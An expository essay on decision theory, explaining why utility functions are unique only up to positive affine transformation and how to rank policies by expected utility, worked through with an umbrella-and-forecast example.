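# Ranking policies by expected utility when utility has no fixed zero or unit

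## Preferences, lotteries, situations and policies

Decision theory studies how to choose, especially when the chooser does not know how things will turn out. In its standard form, expected-utility theory, the chooser assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, the chooser multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability under that option and adds up the results, then prefers the option with the highest total. An option can be a single act, such as taking an umbrella, or a policy, which is a rule that settles in advance what to do in every situation the chooser might face. A hospital's triage protocol is a policy.

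Utilities have no natural zero or unit. If we multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, the new numbers describe that person's preferences exactly as well as the old ones did. This change, called a positive affine transformation, replaces a utility function u with au + b, where a is greater than zero and b is any number. Ranking policies by expected utility therefore means using numbers that are partly arbitrary, so we need to know which part is arbitrary.

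### Outcomes and preferences

A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She cares about three things: getting soaked, having to carry the umbrella, and staying dry without it. Each of these is an outcome, meaning a complete description of how things turn out in every respect the decision-maker cares about. The description can leave out anything she doesn't care about. This walker doesn't mind the weather as long as she stays dry, so carrying the umbrella through a downpour and carrying it under a clear sky are the same outcome for her. Someone who hated wet umbrellas would need a fourth outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a very similar example, in which walking with an umbrella is equally comfortable in rain and in sunshine.

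Because outcomes are complete, a utility function assigns a value to each whole outcome, not to its parts separately. In an example from the Arbital article *Utility function*, one helping of ice cream has utility 5, two have 7, three have 7.5, and four have 3 because the fourth causes a stomach ache. These utilities are consistent, even though no fixed utility per helping would produce them.

A preference is a comparison between options. The walker prefers one outcome to another if she finds it more desirable, and she is indifferent if she finds each at least as desirable as the other. Economists of the "revealed preference" school identify preference with what a person chooses or would choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The arithmetic is the same on either view, and it requires that the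 walker can compare any two options and that her comparisons never form a cycle.

Given that much, and a finite list of outcomes, we can easily assign numbers to the outcomes by giving higher numbers to better ones. The result is an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The walker likes being soaked least and staying dry without the umbrella most, so we can assign 0 to soaked, 6 to umbrella and 10 to dry. We could also use 0, 1 and 10, or −50, 2 and 3, because they give the same order.

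Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists argued that we are only entitled to say how a person ranks options. They held that choices are the only evidence of utility, and that a choice of tea over coffee shows which the person likes better but not by how much. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that if this "ordinalist" position is right, which act has the highest expected utility will often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

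In the walker's case, suppose the chance of rain is one half. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she is equally likely to get a utility of 0 or 10, so her expected utility is 5. Taking it gives her 6, so she should take it. If we replace the 6 with 4, the three outcomes stay in the same order, so an ordinalist has no grounds to object to the change. But leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4.

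### Lotteries and the sizes of gaps

The average is meaningful only if the gaps between the numbers are meaningful too. A utility function with meaningful gaps is called cardinal. The walker's ordering of the three outcomes doesn't determine the size of the gaps, so we need to find some other fact about her that could.

Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 where to look, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944, in the book that founded game theory. They looked at choices among risks. A lottery, in the sense they needed, is a probability distribution over outcomes: a list of what might happen, with a probability for each item, the probabilities adding up to one. A sure outcome is the special case in which one item has probability one. The expected utility of a lottery L, which yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, is

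EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

The walker can now choose between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery between the other two outcomes, staying dry without it or getting soaked. If the lottery gives her a 95 per cent chance of staying dry, she takes it. If it gives her 20 per cent, she keeps the umbrella. She is indifferent at some probability in between, say 0.6. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility, and we assign 0 to getting soaked and 10 to staying dry without the umbrella, then carrying the umbrella must have a utility of 6. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but finds umbrellas nearly as bad as a soaking. He might be indifferent when the chance of staying dry is only 0.1, so carrying the umbrella has a utility of 1 for him on the same scale. The two walkers will therefore behave quite differently when it might rain.

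So the numbers 0, 6 and 10 now represent more than the order of the outcomes. From here on, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected values rank lotteries as the decision-maker does. This is a much stricter requirement than ranking the outcomes correctly, and whether the numbers meet it depends on which gambles the walker would accept. Many writers also interpret the gaps between the numbers as strengths of desire, which is natural but goes beyond the evidence those gambles provide.

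It also follows that utility is not money, or some further good that people seek money or dry clothes to get. In Arbital's example, a person chooses between a certain $1,000,000 and an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing. The gamble is worth five dollars more on average, but most people would refuse it because the second million would change their lives far less than the first. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for the million and 1.2 for the larger sum already include this shrinking value of extra money. They fit the refusal, since the certain million has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has 0.6.

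The choice of 0 and 10 for the two ends remains arbitrary. Temperature scales involve the same kind of choice. On the Celsius scale, water freezes at 0 and boils at 100, while Fahrenheit has a different zero and a smaller degree. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which is a positive affine transformation. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius become 50 and 68 Fahrenheit, so the second figure is twice the first only in Celsius. The ratio between two differences, however, stays the same. The same conversion turns the walker's utilities of 0, 6 and 10 into 32, 42.8 and 50. The step from soaked to umbrella is one and a half times the step from umbrella to dry both before the conversion (6 against 4) and after it (10.8 against 7.2).

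Measurement theorists call this an interval scale. Length, by contrast, has a natural zero, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. Physicists eventually found an absolute zero for temperature too, but preferences among lotteries give utility no such zero. The walker's 0 for a soaking is a starting point someone chose, and it does not mean that a soaking is worthless, neutral or the worst possible outcome.

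### Situations and policies

From here on, the walker hears a forecast of either "wet" or "dry" before she goes out. It is "wet" with probability 0.4, and rain then follows with probability 0.8. It is "dry" with probability 0.6, and rain then follows with probability 0.1. After hearing the forecast, she takes the umbrella or leaves it. Her utilities are, as before, 0 for getting soaked, 6 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, and 10 for staying dry without it. The probabilities might come from the weather service's records or might be her own degrees of confidence. The example works the same way in either case. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that preferences meeting certain conditions determine a person's degrees of confidence along with her utilities.

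She faces two situations, one for each forecast ("wet" or "dry"). Points of choice that a decision-maker cannot tell apart are one situation, and she cannot see whether rain is on its way. "Wet forecast, rain coming" and "wet forecast, no rain coming" are therefore the same situation, and so are the two points with a dry forecast.

Game theorists represent such problems as trees that branch at every move and every chance event, and they call a set of points that a player cannot tell apart an information set. Card games are the usual example. The lecture notes from MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) use a small version of poker, in which a player who cannot see the opponent's card must treat all deals that differ only in that card the same way.

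A policy is a rule giving one action for each situation. Game theorists call this a "strategy", and *Representations of Games*, a textbook section, defines it the same way, as a function from information sets to actions, with the same action at every point inside a set. "Take the umbrella exactly when it is going to rain" is not a policy the walker could have, because it requires different actions at points she cannot distinguish. With two situations and two actions in each, she has four policies.

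| Policy | Forecast "wet" | Forecast "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Always take | take | take |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take |
| Never take | leave | leave |

Each row is a complete policy, with an action for every situation, including those that never come about. On a morning when the forecast is "wet", the walker's policy still contains an action for "dry". MathWorld's *Extensive-Form Game* makes the same point about strategies in general. Because a policy covers every situation, the number of possible policies grows fast. Ten situations with two actions each would give 1,024.

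Each policy gives the walker a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Once the walker chooses a policy, the chances of the forecasts and of the rain determine how likely each of the three outcomes is. "Always take" gives the umbrella for certain, and the other three policies give mixtures of outcomes. A utility function that ranks lotteries can therefore rank policies too.

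The practice of treating a whole rule as the object of choice has two main sources, both from around 1950. One is Harold Kuhn's work on game trees. Kuhn (1950), in *Extensive Games*, and in a longer paper three years later, developed the tree form that von Neumann had introduced in the 1920s. The general definition that game theorists use, including information sets, comes from Kuhn. The other source is statistics. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing only a sample. On Wald's account, the inspector chooses a decision function, which is a rule that specifies, for every run of test results, whether to accept, reject or go on testing.

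Wald judged such a rule by its risk, the expected loss from wrong verdicts plus the expected cost of the tests. One of his examples compares two rules for deciding from nine noisy readings whether an unknown quantity is above zero. One rule uses the average of the readings and the other uses their median. The rules usually agree on a given set of readings, and when they disagree the median may happen to be right. But across all the sets of readings that might occur, the average rule errs less often wherever an error carries a penalty. Wald therefore ranked it higher as a policy, which he could not have done from a single sample.

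The walker has every probability she needs, but Wald's inspector does not. Wald thought that in many statistical problems nobody can put a probability on the unknown quantity itself, and much of his book is about what to do in that case.

Her utilities are less secure. The figure 6 came from her indifference between the umbrella and a particular lottery, together with the assumption that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Someone who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the figure. To justify such numbers, we need to know what her preferences must be like for any utility function to fit them, and why all the functions that fit differ only in zero and unit. Even if the numbers are justified, we still need to ask what we can conclude from them. If one policy had an expected utility of 8 and another of 4, the first would not thereby be twice as good, because the walker is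 free to add 100 to every utility, which would change the values to 108 and 104.

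## Why utility has no fixed zero or unit

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the ranking of lotteries by expected utility from four conditions on a person's preferences, none of which assigns a number to any outcome. If her preferences among lotteries meet the conditions, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries as she does, and every other such function differs from it only in zero and unit. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern first published their proof in 1947, in the second edition of their book, and that it is rather hard to follow. Later writers improved the proof and slightly restated the conditions, which I give here in a modern form.

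### Four conditions on preferences

We write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries. We assume the walker cares only about the overall probabilities, so she treats a half chance of a half chance of a soaking as a quarter chance of a soaking.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries she either prefers one or is indifferent. The walker has to be able to compare carrying the umbrella to a 70 per cent chance of staying dry, and she probably can. It is less clear that we should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone with no view on this is not indifferent, because a slight improvement to one option would not make her prefer it. Many philosophers therefore doubt that rationality requires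 completeness. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

Transitivity means that a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Suppose someone violates it by preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If she starts with juice, she will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to get the juice back. Transitivity also applies to indifference, where it is more demanding than it looks. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, points out that if a person is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by less than some fixed amount, however small, transitivity makes her indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

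Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some probability p makes her indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C. For the walker, who ranks the umbrella in the middle, that probability is 0.6. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that even a tiny chance of them is not worth taking for a modest gain. Many people who say that no probability of death is worth accepting for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 note, at a tiny risk of being hit by a car, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Fishburn thinks continuity is assumed mostly so that utilities can be real numbers. Without it, a person could find one thing infinitely worse than another, which no real number could represent.

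Independence means that if the walker likes A at least as much as B, then for any C and any probability p she likes pA + (1 − p)C at least as much as pB + (1 − p)C, and a strict preference stays strict as long as p is above zero. Suppose she prefers the umbrella to an even chance of staying dry or getting soaked. A friend then offers to toss a coin and cancel the outing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets either the umbrella or the even gamble, whichever she picked beforehand. Her choice makes no difference if the coin lands heads, so the possible cancellation gives her no reason to change her mind. Critics of expected-utility theory mostly criticize this condition, using examples in which people violate it and don't seem foolish.

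### Building the utility function

The proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the numbers. Denti gives a short version for cases with a best and a worst outcome, which always exist when the list of outcomes is finite. The walker's best outcome is staying dry without the umbrella, and her worst is getting soaked. We assign 1 to the best and 0 to the worst. Let G(p) be the gamble that keeps her dry with probability p and soaks her otherwise.

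Independence implies that she must prefer a higher p to a lower one. For example, we can show that she must prefer G(0.7) to G(0.5). She prefers staying dry to a soaking, so she prefers G(0.7), which gives a 0.7 chance of staying dry and a soaking otherwise, to a certain soaking. G(0.5) is the same as getting G(0.7) with probability 5/7 and a certain soaking with probability 2/7. This replaces a 2/7 chance of G(0.7) with something worse, so by independence she must prefer G(0.7) to G(0.5).

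By continuity, each outcome has some p at which she is indifferent between that outcome and G(p), and only one, because she prefers G(p) when p is higher. That p is the outcome's utility. The umbrella's utility is 0.6, which is the earlier 6 on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10.

We still have to check that expected values of these numbers rank every lottery correctly. Take a lottery with a 0.5 chance of the umbrella, a 0.4 chance of staying dry without it and a 0.1 chance of a soaking. She is indifferent between the umbrella and G(0.6), so by independence we can replace the umbrella with G(0.6) without making the lottery better or worse for her. The lottery then has only two outcomes, and the chance of staying dry without an umbrella is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.7. She is therefore indifferent between the original lottery and G(0.7). The same sum gives the original lottery's expected utility,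 which is also 0.7. Any lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. She prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function meets all four conditions. Anyone who denies that rational preferences have to fit a utility function must reject at least one of the conditions.

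### What the preferences leave open

We chose the 0 and the 1, and the walker's preferences then determined the 0.6. To show that the zero and unit are all we are free to choose, we need to prove that changing them never alters the ranking, and that any other change does.

Suppose u represents her preferences, and replace it with au + b, where a is greater than zero. The expected value of the new function for any lottery is

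p₁(au(O₁) + b) + … + pₙ(au(Oₙ) + b) = a × EU(L) + b.

If every utility u is replaced by au + b, where a is positive, a lottery's expected utility E[u] becomes aE[u] + b. The constant b is unchanged because the probabilities add up to one. Since every lottery's expected utility is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same constant, their ranking stays the same, including any ties. A negative a would reverse the ranking, and an a of zero would give all lotteries the same expected utility.

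For the other half, suppose that u and v both represent her preferences by their expected values. Pick two outcomes that she is not indifferent between, say dry and soaked, and set

a = [v(dry) − v(soaked)] / [u(dry) − u(soaked)] and b = v(soaked) − a × u(soaked).

Both functions put dry above soaked, so a is positive. With these values, v = au + b holds for the two reference outcomes. Now take the umbrella. She is indifferent between it and G(0.6), and both functions have to respect that, so

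u(umbrella) = 0.6 u(dry) + 0.4 u(soaked) and v(umbrella) = 0.6 v(dry) + 0.4 v(soaked).

The 0.6 is the same in both equations because it is a fact about her preferences. Substituting au + b for v on the right-hand side of the equation for v gives v(umbrella) = a × u(umbrella) + b. If someone assigns 100 to a soaking and 120 to staying dry, then a = 20 and b = 100 relative to our scale from 0 to 1, and they must assign 112 to the umbrella.

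Fishburn's proof also covers outcomes outside the reference pair. Suppose a friend might drive the walker to the door, which she likes even better than a dry walk, and she is indifferent between the dry walk and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the lift and a 0.2 chance of a soaking. On our scale 1 = 0.8 × u(lift), so the lift has a utility of 1.25. On the other scale 120 = 0.8 × v(lift) + 20, so v(lift) is 125, which is again 20 × 1.25 + 100. For an outcome worse than a soaking, we use a lottery between that outcome and the dry walk, with the chances set so that she is indifferent between the lottery and the soaking. These cases cover every remaining outcome, so v = au + b for all outcomes. Many writers call this uniqueness "up to positive linear transformation".

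A change of scale that keeps the outcomes in order can still change the ranking of policies. Taking square roots on the scale from 0 to 10 turns the utilities 0, 6 and 10 into 0, about 2.45 and about 3.16, in the same order as before. Under the policy "never take", the walker stays dry with probability 0.62, since she escapes the rain on a fifth of the "wet" mornings and nine tenths of the "dry" ones. With the original utilities, "never take" has an expected utility of 6.2 and ranks above "always take", at 6. With the square roots, "never take" falls to about 1.96 and ranks below "always take", at about 2.45. The umbrella's position between soaked and dry has moved from 60 per cent of the way to about 77 per cent, so the square roots represent the preferences of a different walker, who would refuse the gamble unless it gave her at least about a 77 per cent chance of staying dry.

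We could show that taking square roots changes the ranking only because we had the right lotteries to compare. If the walker ranked only sure outcomes, the square roots would represent her ranking as well as the original utilities do. If she also compared the umbrella with G(0.62), but with no other gamble, any umbrella utility above 0 and below 6.2 would fit her answers. Fishburn notes that when the set of lotteries is too sparse, non-affine transformations may also preserve the ranking. For each other outcome, the proof uses the mixture of the reference outcomes that is ranked equal to it. Nobody knows in advance which mixture that will be, so the standard theorem includes all of them.

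The proof also requires two outcomes between which the decision-maker is not indifferent. Every constant function represents the preferences of someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Any two constant functions differ by a constant, so the result still holds trivially, but there is no difference in utility to use as a unit, and the formula for a would divide by zero.

### Other mixtures, and probabilities of one's own

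The argument works for any set whose members can be mixed, two at a time, in any proportion, as long as the mixing follows a few rules. Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved this in 1953 and called such a set a mixture set. One rule is that all of x and none of y is just x, and another is that the order of mixing doesn't matter. They needed only a weak form of independence, under which a person who is indifferent between x and z is also indifferent between a half-and-half mixture of x with y and a half-and-half mixture of z with y. To make up for this, they assumed a somewhat stronger form of continuity. As Qin and Shubik (2015) restate the theorem, the resulting utility function is again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

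Real options don't always mix. O'Callaghan illustrates this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's example of a glass of milk, a glass of tea and a cup of coffee. People often choose among blends of milk and tea but hardly ever among blends of tea and coffee. He extends the Herstein–Milnor theorem to sets in which only some pairs have mixtures.

So far, the probabilities have come with the lotteries, but Savage dropped that assumption. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the decision-maker has preferences among acts. Her preferences among bets show which events she finds more probable. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and cares about the coin only because of the prize, she thinks heads more likely. Savage showed that, given his conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits her preferences, together with a utility function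 that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. He too has to exclude the person who is indifferent between all acts, and he has to suppose that events divide into ever smaller ones. *Expected utility and mathematical expectation* points out that this second condition requires infinitely many states.

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found an easier way to derive utilities and probabilities from preferences. They allowed an act to give a lottery with known chances in each state. For example, a horse race might decide which roulette wheel to spin. These acts can be mixed state by state, so most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument carries over, and the uniqueness result is the same as Savage's. Both theories assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If utility can vary with the state, preferences no longer determine the probabilities uniquely.

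### Utility without invented gambles

Savage's theory requires preferences over some very odd acts, because it counts every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes a similar complaint about gambles in general. To include fine weather in a lottery, we have to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, which is impossible.

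Richard Jeffrey built a theory that does not use such gambles, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the conditions and the proof in the 1960s. In this theory, preferences, utilities and probabilities all apply to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of the swim is the average of the utilities of swimming with cramp and swimming without it, weighted by how likely each is given that I swim. Swimming with cramp can be divided further by whether I drown, and each case can always be divided again, so the theory has no ultimate outcomes of the kind we have been using.

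Instead of independence, Bolker assumed that if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" never ranks above both or below both. He also needed a condition called impartiality, which ensures that different tests of whether two propositions are equally probable give the same result. Jeffrey admitted that impartiality "is there because we need it".

If preferences meet these conditions, a pair of functions, P for probability and U for utility, represents them. But a great many other pairs do so as well. Bolker proved that P′ and U′ represent the same preferences exactly when

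U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d) and P′ = P × (cU + d)

for numbers that satisfy three requirements. The product ad must exceed bc, which keeps the ranking in order. The quantity cU + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to one. And cU + d must be positive for every proposition, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Mathematicians call the change in U a fractional linear transformation. A positive affine transformation is the special case in which c is 0 and d is 1, and it leaves the probabilities as they were.

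An employee is waiting for a letter that will announce a promotion, no change, or a demotion. The table gives one pair of functions and a second pair that we get from the first by setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

| The letter announces | U | P | U′ | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promotion | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/8 |
| promotion or no change | 1/3 | 3/4 | 2/7 | 7/8 |
| no change | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
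| promotion or demotion | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| no change or demotion | −1/3 | 3/4 | −2/5 | 5/8 |
| demotion | −1 | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 |

U and U′ put the six propositions in the same order, with the same tie. In each pair, the utility of a combined proposition is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts. But the gap between no change and demotion equals the gap between promotion and no change under U, and is three times as large under U′. A promotion and a demotion are equally likely under P, while the promotion is three times as likely under P′. We can't tell from the employee's preferences which pair is right, because the demotion is worse under U′ but less likely under P′, and the two differences exactly offset each other.

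We could decide between U and U′ by asking whether she would swap a letter announcing no change for a fair coin toss between promotion and demotion. She should be indifferent under U, since both options are worth 0, but refuse under U′, since the coin toss is then worth −2/3. Jeffrey left out such comparisons because a coin toss doesn't determine the letter's contents. Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains the extra freedom by noting that other theories use a richer set of preferences, including preferences about gambles with arbitrary probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep their own probabilities when we combine them, so we have less evidence for fixing the numbers.

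The affine result holds again if U has no upper or lower limit. In the example, c = 1/2 is allowed only if every proposition has a utility above −2, since otherwise cU + d would not always be positive. If utilities run arbitrarily far in both directions, any nonzero c makes cU + d zero or negative for some proposition. Broome remarks that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explained intuitively what is special about preferences with unbounded utilities of this kind. He adds that theories that allow arbitrary gambles rule out such preferences, because one could use these utilities to build a gamble of infinite value, as in the St Petersburg game, where a prize doubles until a coin lands heads.

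Adding information can also narrow the choice of probability and utility functions. James Joyce adds conditions on which propositions the person finds more probable than others, and Richard Bradley lets her have preferences about conditionals, propositions of the form "if this, then that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either addition yields a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Settling the probabilities is enough because if P′ has to equal P, then cU + d must be 1 for every proposition, which forces c to be zero unless the person is indifferent to everything. The walker's probabilities are settled in this way if she takes her chances of rain from the weather service's records.

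### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Suppose the walker's utilities are 0 for getting soaked, 6 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for a dry walk without one, up to a choice of zero and unit. Does it follow that going from getting soaked to carrying an umbrella is 1.5 times as large an improvement as going from carrying an umbrella to the dry walk?

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra sum of money is worth less to a person the richer she already is, and that she should judge a risky venture by the average of these subjective values. He assumed that people have these values independently of any risk. In the 1920s and 1930s several economists worked out how one might measure them without lotteries. In Fishburn's illustration, you find the sum for which you prefer $100 to that sum exactly as strongly as you prefer that sum to nothing. If the sum is $40, then $40 is halfway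 in value between nothing and $100. Finding further midpoints in the same way fills in the rest of the scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method instead takes the halfway point to be the sum you would accept in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing.

You could answer $40 to the question about strength of preference and $30 to the question about the gamble without contradicting yourself. For this reason, Fishburn writes v for Bernoulli's utility and u for von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and he insists that neither need be an affine transformation of the other. The four conditions involve only preferences between lotteries, not comparisons of how strong those preferences are, which is why the economist William Baumol called u "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". According to Fishburn, the confusion between the two kinds of utility took about a decade to clear up, partly because economists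 had long used "utility" to mean psychic satisfaction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same construction as a way to measure how far apart a person's options are in desirability. This reading requires the added premise that she is neutral toward risks to value, neither avoiding nor seeking them for their own sake. Defenders of the premise can point out that an outcome is supposed to include everything she cares about. If she hates suspense or regret, those belong in the description of the outcome, and it is hard to see what else could make her cautious. They can also ask what "half as much better again" could mean if it doesn't say something about the risks a person would take.

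The premise may be true, but the four conditions don't establish it. Suppose a walker's strengths of preference are in the proportions 0, 6 and 10, and she ranks lotteries by the average of the square roots of those numbers. She meets all four conditions, because she ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function. If we asked her about gambles, we would assign her umbrella a utility of 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, although the strength of her preference for it is 6. To rank policies we need the 7.7, because choosing a policy means choosing a lottery, and the 7.7 already includes her caution.

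Measuring strength of preference directly can leave utilities undetermined when there are few outcomes. If the walker tells us only that the step from soaked to umbrella is larger than the step from umbrella to dry, the umbrella could have any utility between 5 and 10. Fishburn notes that with a finite list of outcomes, this method fixes the scale only if the outcomes are evenly spaced or if we place them within a richer set.

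Bernoulli's values have no natural zero or unit either, because comparing strengths of preference only compares the gaps between values. Two people may rank every lottery over three holiday destinations the same way, even though one finds the destinations range from terrible to wonderful and the other finds they range from bad to quite bad. If they also agree about which outcomes lie midway in value between others, neither their choices among lotteries nor their comparisons of preference strength will reveal this difference.

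## How the expected utility of a policy is defined

A utility function ranks lotteries over outcomes, so to rank policies we need to find the lottery each policy gives. The walker has only two forecasts and two actions, so a few multiplications are enough. For larger problems, game theorists draw a tree and use it to find the probabilities.

### The decision tree

The tree starts at a single point and branches at every move until it reaches its end points. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns every branching point either to chance or to the decision-maker. At a chance point, each branch has a fixed probability, and the probabilities add up to one. At a choice point, the branches are the available actions. The outcome at each end point z has a utility u(z). The definition also groups the choice points into situations. All the points in one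 situation must offer the same actions, since otherwise the decision-maker could tell them apart by checking which actions were available.

In the walker's tree, chance determines the forecast and then whether it rains. The walker, who has heard only the forecast, then takes the umbrella or leaves it. The tree has four choice points in two situations, and eight end points with only three different outcomes. We could also draw the tree with the rain after her choice, since umbrellas don't affect the weather. Each situation would then contain a single choice point, and all the results below would be the same.

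### From policies to lotteries

The walker's four policies are pure, meaning that each one gives a definite action for every situation. She could also choose at random, in two ways. With a mixed policy, she draws one pure policy at random before anything happens and sticks to it, for example by tossing a coin at breakfast between "always take" and "never take". With a behavioural policy, she makes a fresh random draw in each situation when she gets there, for example by hearing the forecast first and then tossing the coin at the door.

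These two coin tosses give her the same lottery, because either way she takes the umbrella with probability one half after each forecast. A toss at breakfast between "follow the forecast" and "defy the forecast" also gives this lottery. Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a decision-maker has perfect recall, meaning she never forgets what she earlier knew or did, then for every mixed policy there is a behavioural policy that gives every end point the same probability, and vice versa. If she does forget, a policy of one kind may have no equivalent of the other kind.

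We write P(z | π) for the probability of ending at z under the policy π. It is the product of the given probabilities at chance points and the policy's own probabilities at choice points along the path from the start of the tree to z. A pure policy gives each action a probability of one or zero. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, therefore write the probability of an end point under a pure policy as the product of the chance probabilities on the path if the policy chooses every action on it, and as zero otherwise. Under "follow the forecast", the end point "wet forecast, rain, umbrella" has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and "wet forecast, rain, no umbrella" has probability zero. The method assumes that the chance probabilities are the same whatever the policy, which is questionable in some decision problems.

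The expected utility of a policy is the sum, over all end points, of probability times utility:

EU(π) = Σ P(z | π) u(z).

For "follow the forecast", four end points have a probability above zero. In two, the forecast is "wet" and she has the umbrella, with probabilities 0.32 and 0.08. In the other two, the forecast is "dry" and she ends up soaked, with probability 0.06, or dry, with probability 0.54. The expected utility is 0.40 × 6 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.54 × 10 = 7.8. The table gives the expected utilities of all four policies, both with her original utilities of 0, 6 and 10 and with 2u + 5, which changes them to 5, 17 and 25.

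| Policy | Soaked | Umbrella | Dry without it | EU with u | EU with 2u + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| Follow the forecast | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 7.8 | 20.6 |
| Defy the forecast | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Never take | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 17.4 |

She should follow the forecast. On both scales, that policy ranks first, "never take" second, "always take" third and "defy the forecast" last. Carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains would give her 0.38 × 6 + 0.62 × 10 = 8.48, but that policy isn't available to her.

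The order of the policies is the same on any other utility scale. Each policy gives a lottery, so by the earlier result for lotteries, replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, turns EU(π) into a EU(π) + b for every policy.

The constant has to be added once per end point, which is easy to get wrong when utility is a sum of rewards. Suppose one route gives a single reward of 3, while a longer route gives two rewards of 1. The first route is better, by 3 to 2. If we add 2 to every reward, the totals become 5 and 6, and the longer route wins because its total includes the constant twice.

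### Counting policies

Each additional situation with two actions doubles the number of pure policies, so ten such situations give 1,024 policies and thirty give more than a billion.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes this as the drawback of turning a series of choices into one choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that this conversion is always possible. It even covers a decision-maker who seems to switch policies halfway through, since her rule for switching is part of a larger policy. But the larger policy is more complicated, and in the worst case we have to evaluate every option to find the best one. We can often avoid this by solving the situations separately, under conditions that the next section examines.

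Many of these policies give the same lottery over end points. Suppose the walker first decides whether to listen to the forecast, and listening is free. She now has four situations: the decision to listen, a "wet" forecast, a "dry" forecast, and setting out without having heard one. With two actions in each, she has sixteen policies. In eight of them she doesn't listen, so the actions they assign to a "wet" or "dry" forecast make no difference. These eight give only two different lotteries, one for taking the umbrella and one for leaving it. The eight policies in which she listens give four different lotteries, because the action they assign to setting out without a forecast makes no difference. The sixteen policies therefore give six different lotteries over end points.

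This follows from the product that defines P(z | π). If a policy never leads to a situation, every path through that situation includes an earlier action that the policy rejects, so the product contains a zero whatever she would do later. This applies only when her own earlier actions rule the situation out. On a morning with a "wet" forecast, her instruction for "dry" has no effect on what happens, but it still counts in the policy's expected utility because there was a 0.6 chance of needing it when she chose the policy.

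### Why randomizing doesn't help

If a mixed policy follows each pure policy π with probability q(π), its expected utility is Σ q(π) EU(π). This is a weighted average of the pure policies' expected utilities, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. For example, if the walker uses the policy of following the forecast with probability 0.9 and the policy of never taking the umbrella with probability 0.1, her expected utility is 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6.2 = 7.64. A mixed policy is as good as the best pure policy only if every pure policy it might follow is equally good.

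The same is true of behavioural policies in nearly all cases. The walker could make all her random draws in advance, one for each situation, which would amount to drawing a pure policy at random. So, as Berker and colleagues note, some pure policy is always optimal as long as no path passes through the same situation twice. The exception is a decision-maker who can't tell whether she has been in the same situation before, like the absent-minded driver in the next section.

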